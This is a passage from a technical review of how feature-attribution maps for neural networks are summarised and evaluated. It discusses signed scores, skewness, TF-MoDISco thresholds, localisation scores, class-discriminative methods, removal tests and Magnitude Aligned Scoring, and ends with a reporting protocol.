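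Hallucinations also differ in kind. In five of the six examples from Sun and colleagues, the LRP map has more negative scores, and they infer that the model relied mainly on language. In the sixth, the model mistook a yellow frisbee for a banana, and the frisbee has positive scores. When a model misidentifies an object, it has visual evidence for the wrong word, so even a perfect attribution method wouldn't give every hallucinated word a long lower tail.

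Sun and colleagues used the signs of LRP scores to fine-tune their captioning models. They gave each feature in the last layer a weight between 0 and 2 based on its relevance, with opposing features below 1 and supporting features above 1. The average precision of frequent object words was 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning for all eight models trained on Flickr30K. On MSCOCO2017, it was higher for five models and slightly lower for three. They didn't test weights based on absolute relevance, so the gains may not come from the signs.

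### Later work on vision-language models

More recent studies of hallucination examine vision-language models, language models that accept images. Several use attention, which is never negative, so their scores have no negative tail. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) sums the attention from an object word to the image over layers 5 to 18 and uses the total to detect hallucinations. It also trains a small classifier on the separate values from all attention heads and finds that other layers contain useful information.

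Whether correct or hallucinated words have more attention to the image can depend on the layer. *HaloProbe* (2026) reports that average image attention in the first ten layers hardly distinguishes the two. In the last ten layers, hallucinated words sometimes have more image attention than correct ones. Too little attention to the image therefore can't be the whole cause of hallucination.

*HaloProbe* also finds that early-layer attention falls quickly as the model writes more words. If hallucinations tend to come later in a description, a difference in attention could partly reflect a word's position. In the captioning experiment, too, a word's position or identity could affect both its map and its chance of being hallucinated. Comparing grounded and hallucinated uses of the same word at similar positions would reduce this problem.

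*Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) objects to summed attention for a different reason, arguing that such global statistics ignore the map's spatial structure. None of the three provides a signed test of the LRP result.

### Skewness in time-series models

Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, used skewness to compare seven attribution methods on time series. Two of their datasets, FordA and FordB, contain sensor recordings with 500 time points and two classes. The third, ElectricDevices, has 96 time points and seven classes.

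In one study, researchers replaced the highest-scoring time points in each series, lowering the threshold step by step from the 99th percentile of the scores to the 25th and stopping if the model's prediction changed. They did this with 16 kinds of replacement, such as zeros, averages and extreme values. For each attribution method, they then plotted the skewness of the maps separately for series whose predictions changed and those whose predictions did not.

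The two distributions barely overlapped for KernelSHAP on FordA. Schlegel and Keim suggest that such a pattern can help in choosing a method, and recommend looking at skewness alongside several kinds of replacement. They present the distributions only as plots, so readers can't compare the size of the separation across methods.

The separation may have little to do with the quality of the explanations. When the researchers replaced single time points on FordA, between 1,743 and 1,746 of the 3,601 predictions changed for six of the seven methods, whichever replacement they used. Such similar counts, close to half the dataset, suggest that removing enough points pushes almost every series into the same class. The series whose predictions didn't change would then be those already in that class.

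In that case, the skewness plot would mostly compare the two classes. Reversing the sign of every score also reverses the sign of the skewness, so the maps for the two classes could be skewed in opposite directions if they explain the same output and evidence for one class counts as evidence against the other. Plotting the skewness separately for each class would show whether it also reflects the method.

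The models were also overfitted. Their accuracy on the training data was 99 percent for both Ford datasets, but on new data it was 89 percent for FordA and 70 percent for FordB. Schlegel and Keim explained predictions on the training data to look for shortcuts the models had learned, so the skewness patterns may not carry over to new data.

### Separate tails in genomics

Researchers in genomics have developed the use of signed tails further. Neural networks can predict from a DNA sequence whether certain proteins will bind to it, and attribution methods score each base, or letter, in the sequence. The program TF-MoDISco searches these scores for recurring patterns, called motifs.

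It must first decide which stretches of DNA have scores that stand out from noise. According to Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, it adds up the scores in a sliding window and compares the totals with a noise distribution. Users can supply this distribution by scoring shuffled sequences. Otherwise the program estimates it from the data, separately for each tail:

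1. It finds the most common window total and subtracts it from all totals, so that the peak lies at zero.
2. It fits one side of a Laplace distribution to the positive totals at each of their 5th, 10th and so on up to 95th percentiles.
3. It keeps the curve that falls fastest as the estimate of positive noise.
4. It repeats the fit for the negative totals, because the noise may be asymmetric.

One side of a Laplace distribution exceeds a value q with probability e^(−λq), where λ sets how fast it falls. Matching the p-quantile q therefore gives

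λ = −ln(1 − p) / q.

Suppose the positive totals have a median of 0.1 and a 95th percentile of 1. The median gives λ = 6.9 and the 95th percentile gives λ = 3.0. If these were the only two fits, the program would keep 6.9. Under that curve, only 0.1 percent of noise windows would exceed 1, but 5 percent of the actual windows do, so most of these would count as signal. The approach assumes that small totals are mostly noise and that noise has a Laplace tail. The developers acknowledge in their release notes (kundajelab, *Releases*) that the Laplace distribution may not be an appropriate fit.

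The program then fits a curve to estimate how likely each total is to come from noise. It again does this separately for positive and negative windows, so the two tails can have different thresholds. An earlier version compared the proportions of noise and real windows above a threshold. According to the release notes, this could hide a high error rate just above the threshold, because much stronger windows improved the average.

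By default, the program replaces the separate positive and negative thresholds with a single threshold for absolute totals if fewer than 3 percent or more than 20 percent of all windows pass. Suppose the separate thresholds were 2 and −0.5, and the replacement is 1. Negative windows with totals between −0.5 and −1 no longer pass, and positive windows with totals between 1 and 2 now do. Users can turn on an option to keep the tails separate.

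Other tools treat the tails differently. tfmodisco lite, a faster rewrite, selects short spans with high absolute scores and then splits them into positive and negative groups. tangermeme, a separate library, has a function that finds only positive spans. Its documentation suggests finding negative ones by running the function on absolute scores and then summing the original scores within each span.

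As with colour channels, the result depends on whether scores are added before or after taking absolute values. If two neighbouring bases score 3 and −3, a tool that takes absolute values first can select them. TF-MoDISco adds the scores in each window first, so it would treat these two as noise, even though both bases strongly affect the prediction.

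## What the distribution leaves out: location, feature identity and correctness

TF-MoDISco's results depend on which bases are neighbours, but means, quantiles, histograms and concentration indices ignore position altogether. A program needs only the sorted list of scores to compute them, and shuffling the scores among the features leaves that list unchanged. For any such statistic T and any reordering π of the d features,

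T(a_π(1), …, a_π(d)) = T(a₁, …, a_d).

Moving Map C's score of 2 to another feature, as in the earlier comparison of distances, therefore changes none of these statistics. The new map also satisfies completeness, because its scores still sum to 2, but it attributes the whole prediction to a feature that previously scored zero.

There are 10 ways to arrange Map C's scores and 453,600 ways to arrange Map A's. Map B has only one arrangement because all its scores are equal. No across-feature statistic can distinguish between different arrangements of the same map's scores.

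A few measures do use position, including JPEG compression and Myana and colleagues' noise metric. *READ* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for video networks, reports one measure that ignores position and one that uses it. Half of the total absolute score in its maps lies in 1.9 to 2.8 percent of the cells, compared with 6.6 to 8.6 percent for a competing method, and shuffling the cells would not change these figures. The other measure, contiguity, is the share of the highest-scoring cells that have another such cell next to them. Shuffling would change contiguity, but it still doesn't test whether a map is correct, because a fixed map that always marks the centre of the frame gets a perfect 1.00 without using the input, the model or the class.

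### Rank correlation and top-k overlap

Comparing two maps feature by feature restores the identity of the features. Spearman's rank correlation compares their full orderings. Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-scoring features of each map:

overlap = (number of features in both top-k sets) / k.

The table compares two maps with rearranged copies of themselves. Reversing Map A gives the first feature the last feature's score, the second feature the second-to-last feature's score, and so on.

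| Comparison with the original | Map A, reversed | Map C, score moved |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mean, quantiles or Gini index | 0 | 0 |
| Rank correlation, signed scores | −0.99 | −0.11 |
| Rank correlation, absolute scores | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Top-k overlap, signed scores | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Top-k overlap, absolute scores | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

Reversing Map A changes the sign of every nonzero score, yet the absolute scores before and after the reversal have a correlation of 0.84 because the scores with large magnitudes are at both ends of the list. The overlap between signed maps should therefore be computed from signed rankings.

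Two random top-k sets share a fraction k/d of their features on average, so the chance level for the top 5 percent of pixels is 5 percent. A near miss also adds nothing to the overlap. If the top 100 pixels form a 10 × 10 block, shifting them one pixel to the right leaves an overlap of 90 percent. If they are isolated from one another, the same shift reduces the overlap to zero, although a viewer would hardly notice it.

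Agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is correct. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong because, as Koenen and Wright argue, methods with different baselines can rank features differently.

### Localisation scores

Localisation scores restore position. Like Sun and colleagues with the captioning maps, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, measure the share of the positive total that falls inside a target region:

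L = (positive score inside the region) / (total positive score).

Suppose the last four features of Map A lie on the object. They have all the positive scores, so L is 1. Reversing the map moves these scores to the first four features, and L drops to 0. Shuffling the scores at random gives an average L of 0.4, which is the object's share of the features.

Rao and colleagues arranged photographs of different classes in 2 × 2 grids and measured L for the cell that contained the class being explained. A uniform map would score 0.25. Most methods that work backwards from the output to the pixels did little better, although LRP did well. When the researchers applied integrated gradients and gradient times input to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, both did about as well as Grad-CAM, which normally uses that layer. Some of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore comes from explaining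 a smaller part of the network.

Location can also reveal structure in noisy signed scores. When Rao and colleagues blurred gradient times input maps for VGG19, an image network, positive scores collected in the correct cell and negative scores outside it. Blurring cancelled neighbouring scores of opposite sign, which left the net score in each area visible. It did not help consistently in networks with batch normalisation, a step that recentres the values between layers.

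A low L can result from the network's behavior rather than a flaw in the attribution method. If a grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one dog may increase the score of the other breed, so a correct map would mark both. Rao and colleagues ruled this out in a second test, DiFull, by giving each cell its own classifier with no connection to the other cells. Any score outside the correct cell is then an error. When they put the same class in two opposite corners, Grad-CAM marked both, although only one could affect the output.

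*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) controls the data instead of the network. It reassigns the labels of training images and adds a manipulation, such as a watermark, to the images of one class, so that a model needs the manipulation to predict well. If the model's accuracy exceeds 95 percent, nearly all the attribution should fall on the manipulated region. Ordinary photographs don't allow this test, because a box around the object shows only where a person would look for evidence, and the model may use something else.

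### AggAtt

A histogram can include thousands of maps but discards position, while a heatmap keeps position but shows only one input. AggAtt, also by Rao and colleagues, averages heatmaps in groups:

1. Place the class to be explained in the same cell of every grid, such as the top left.
2. Compute a map for every grid and sort the maps by L, from best to worst.
3. Divide them at the 2nd, 5th, 50th, 95th and 98th percentiles.
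4. Average the maps in each group pixel by pixel and display the six averages.

With 2,000 grids, the six groups contain 40, 60, 900, 900, 60 and 40 maps. The small groups at the ends show rare successes and failures. RISE hides random parts of an image and records the output. On DiFull, its averages were well localised for about half of the maps and noisy for the rest, which a mean L would not have shown.

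Averaging the maps works because the target is always in the same place. Objects in ordinary photographs appear in different positions, so the average map would be a blur. Sorting also affects the result because the top group contains maps chosen for their high scores in the target cell. Even random coarse maps sorted this way would show some concentration in that cell, so the middle groups are better evidence of a method's typical performance.

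### Would another class get the same map?

The distribution for one class can't show whether another class would receive the same map. Consider a classifier with two logits:

- cat: 5x₁ + x₂
- dog: 5x₁ − x₂

If both features equal 1, gradient times input gives scores of (5, 1) for "cat" and (5, −1) for "dog". The first feature dominates both maps, but it adds the same amount to both logits and so doesn't affect the probabilities. Only the second feature separates the classes. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh) identifies shifts shared by all logits as a source of distortion in Grad-CAM and similar methods.

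Attention weights don't depend on the output class, so the top-k overlap between any two classes is always 100 percent. Brocki and Chung (2023) note in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* that attention maps can still outline objects well.

*Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) measured the average Euclidean distance between maps for two classes. The maps hardly differed for guided backpropagation, but differed much more for the gradient, SmoothGrad and LRP. A large average can be misleading, however. For deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, the two maps were sometimes almost identical, and at other times one was entirely zero because its class had a negative logit. The zero maps produced large distances without identifying any features that distinguish the classes.

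In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) compared the top 5 percent of pixels in the maps for a network's two most probable classes. They used four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested whether the median overlap was significantly below 50 percent. They used Grad-CAM and four of its variants as baselines, and repeated the test on DenseNet with a different layer.

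| Method | Networks with a median overlap significantly below 50% | Also on DenseNet's other layer? |
|---|---|---|
| CASE | ConvNeXt, DenseNet, ResNet, VGG | Yes |
| ScoreCAM | ConvNeXt, DenseNet, ResNet | Yes |
| Grad-CAM++ | ConvNeXt, DenseNet, VGG | No |
| LayerCAM | ConvNeXt, DenseNet | No |
| Grad-CAM | DenseNet | No |
| AblationCAM | DenseNet | No |

The 50 percent threshold is lenient, because a median overlap of 45 percent could pass even though it is nine times the chance level. A small p-value doesn't show how far below 50 percent the overlap was. A high overlap isn't always an error, because if the two most probable classes are similar breeds of dog, the same face and fur may support both.

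CASE has an advantage in this test because it removes shared evidence by design. It takes the gradient γ of the target class at a late layer, averages the gradients of the three classes most often confused with it to get γ̄, and subtracts the component of γ that points in the direction of γ̄:

γ⊥ = γ − (γ · γ̄ / ‖γ̄‖²) γ̄.

For example, if γ is (3, 1) and γ̄ is (1, 1), the result is (1, −1). The second component supports the target class, but it becomes negative because that support is weaker than the shared direction would predict. CASE maps therefore show what distinguishes a class from its competitors, which can differ from what supports the class.

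Removing the top 5 percent of pixels reduced the network's confidence about as much for CASE as for the other methods on DenseNet and ResNet. On VGG, the drop was 0.132 for CASE, 0.147 for ScoreCAM and 0.154 for LayerCAM. Williamson and colleagues also write in their discussion that Grad-CAM++ did better than CASE on VGG, but its drop in their table is smaller, at 0.102.

### Comparing scores across classes

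Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, use another kind of distribution, one pixel's scores for several classes. They compute a map for each class and apply a softmax to the scores at every pixel, which converts them into shares that sum to 1. With a temperature of 0.1, the share of class c at pixel i is

mᵢ,c = exp(aᵢ,c / 0.1) / Σₖ exp(aᵢ,ₖ / 0.1).

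They multiply each score by its share, but set the score to zero unless the share exceeds an equal split by at least 0.01. If a pixel scores 0.8 for "zebra" and 0.6 for "bison", the shares are 0.88 and 0.12, so the zebra score becomes 0.70 and the bison score 0.

The result depends on which classes the researcher includes. If a pixel scores 0.8 for both animals and they are the only classes, each share is 0.5, which is an equal split, so the pixel disappears from both maps. Adding two classes that score zero leaves the shares at almost 0.5 but lowers an equal split to 0.25, so the pixel stays in both maps. The method can remove features that all the included classes share while keeping those that only some share.

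The shares also depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing the scores for zebra and bison by ten reduces the zebra's share from 0.88 to 0.55, so the maps need a common scale before this step.

The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50. The first two columns of results give localisation scores for grids of four photographs and for objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The third is from an insertion test, which restores the pixels of a blurred image, starting with the highest-scoring, and measures how quickly the network's confidence recovers.

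| Method | Grid, before → after | COCO, before → after | Insertion, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 → 0.89 | 0.15 → 0.22 | 0.63 → 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.73 → 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 → 0.58 | 0.13 → 0.15 | 0.56 → 0.57 |

The gains on the grids were large partly because Walter and colleagues compared exactly the four classes in each grid, which gave their procedure information about the competing objects that the original methods lacked. Insertion scores barely changed, and several fell for a vision transformer. Walter and colleagues suggest that insertion tests give higher scores to maps that mark the whole object, while their maps mark only its distinctive parts, such as the handle of a mug.

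The paper is now titled *Hidden in Plain Sight* and reports improvements of up to a factor of two across 18 attribution methods and seven architectures. In the revised abstract, Walter and colleagues name using logits as a main cause of unspecific maps.

### Removal tests

An attribution map can get a high localisation score for highlighting evidence that the model doesn't use. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) describes classifiers that relied mainly on the features of one of their two classes. Maps for the other class still had high localisation scores, but removing the highlighted pixels did not confirm that those pixels mattered.

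A deletion test can distinguish two maps that have the same histogram. It removes features from the highest-scoring to the lowest and measures the area under the curve of the model's output, where a lower area is better. Suppose a model returns 2x₁, all ten features equal 1 and deletion sets them to 0. If Map C's score is on the first feature, the output falls to zero at the first step, and the area is 0.05 of the maximum. If the score is on the seventh feature instead, the first deletion has no effect, and the area is between 0.15 and 0.95 of the maximum, depending on the order in which the program deletes the nine tied features.

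An insertion test adds features instead of removing them, so a larger area under the curve is better. In one setting of *Learn to Rank* (2026), integrated gradients does better than Grad-CAM on both tests, with a deletion score of 0.156 against 0.254 and an insertion score of 0.506 against 0.456.

Deletion creates images unlike the training data, so part of the change in output may come from the replacement. Rao and colleagues note that a blanked-out patch can still influence a network through its shape and position.

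Unlike a histogram, removal tests use the order of the features and ignore the size of the scores. Scores of (4, 3, 2, 1) and (97, 3, 2, 1) give the same result, although their distributions are very different.

### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, proposed Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) to include the sizes. After each step k of an insertion test, it compares two quantities:

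- The model response MRₖ is the probability of the class, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- The density response DRₖ is the share of the map's total absolute score that belongs to the features inserted so far.

The gap between them is a penalty, which MAS subtracts for insertion and adds for deletion:

MAS_ins = (1/N) Σ (MRₖ − |MRₖ − DRₖ|),

MAS_del = (1/N) Σ (MRₖ + |MRₖ − DRₖ|).

In the deletion test, both responses fall from 1 to 0. Walker and colleagues also clip and rescale the resulting curves and recommend reporting MAS_ins − MAS_del as a combined score.

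Suppose inserting four features one at a time raises the model response to 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. The three maps below rank the features in the same order (with ties in the third broken to match), so each scores 0.75 on an ordinary insertion test.

| Scores | Density response | Mean penalty | MAS_ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.40, 0.70, 0.90, 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 14, 13, 12, 11 | 0.28, 0.54, 0.78, 1 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
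| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 1 | 0.235 | 0.515 |

Walker and colleagues tested MAS on two image datasets and two networks. Adding a constant to every score changed all the MAS metrics but never changed the five ordinary insertion and deletion metrics. They measured how consistently each metric ranked three attribution methods from image to image, where 1 means the same ranking every time. For ResNet-101 on ImageNet, using MAS raised consistency from 0.479 to 0.634 for insertion and from 0.378 to 0.678 for deletion. MAS rankings also changed less than the ordinary rankings when they replaced removed pixels with random values or the dataset average.

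Part of this consistency may come from how concentrated the scores are. The density response depends only on the sorted absolute scores, and the area under its curve is (1 + G)/2, where G is the Gini index. If the model response is above the density response at every step, the expression for MAS_ins simplifies to the density response, so the score is just a rescaled Gini index.

This probably happened in Walker and colleagues' example of a warplane. A variant of integrated gradients had a model response of 0.992 and a penalty of 0.183, for a score of 0.809. Guided backpropagation had a model response of 0.975 and a penalty of 0.067, for a score of 0.908. Model responses this close to 1 leave little room for the density response to be higher. If the density response never exceeded the model response, the scores correspond to Gini indices of about 0.62 and 0.82, and guided backpropagation scored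 higher because its map was more concentrated. Comparing MAS with the Gini index on the same maps would show how much the removal test adds.

MAS can also penalise correct scores, because it measures the model response in probabilities. Suppose ten features each add 1 to the logit difference between two classes, raising it from −5 to 5. The correct map is uniform, like Map B, but the probability rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so the mean penalty is about 0.11. Another problem is that MAS uses absolute scores, so a feature that strongly opposes the class adds as much to the density response as one that strongly supports it.

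### A reporting protocol

Each summary in the table needs some information to interpret it and a check that covers what it omits.

| Summary | Report with it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or sum | Output explained, baseline and units | Compare the sum with the change in the output, if the method should satisfy completeness |
| Spread, quantiles or histogram | Rescaling rule and share of zeros | Rank correlation and top-k overlap between the maps |
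| Lower tail | Whether the method can return negative scores | Remove only the most negative features and see whether the output rises |
| Concentration index | Number of features and resolution | Localisation score and removal test on the same maps |
| Mean absolute score across inputs | Number of inputs and maximum score | Shuffle the feature's values across inputs and measure the loss of accuracy |
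| Any summary for one class | The class and its closest competitor | Top-k overlap between the two classes' maps |

The localisation and removal tests also need a control, such as a shuffled copy of each map. The copy has exactly the same score distribution, so any difference in the results comes from where the scores are. However, shuffling single pixels scatters the high scores, and removing scattered pixels can affect a network differently from removing one connected patch. The same method's map for another image is a useful second control because it keeps the method's typical texture. Researchers should publish the results for the worst few percent of inputs alongside the median, with heatmaps of some of those failures.
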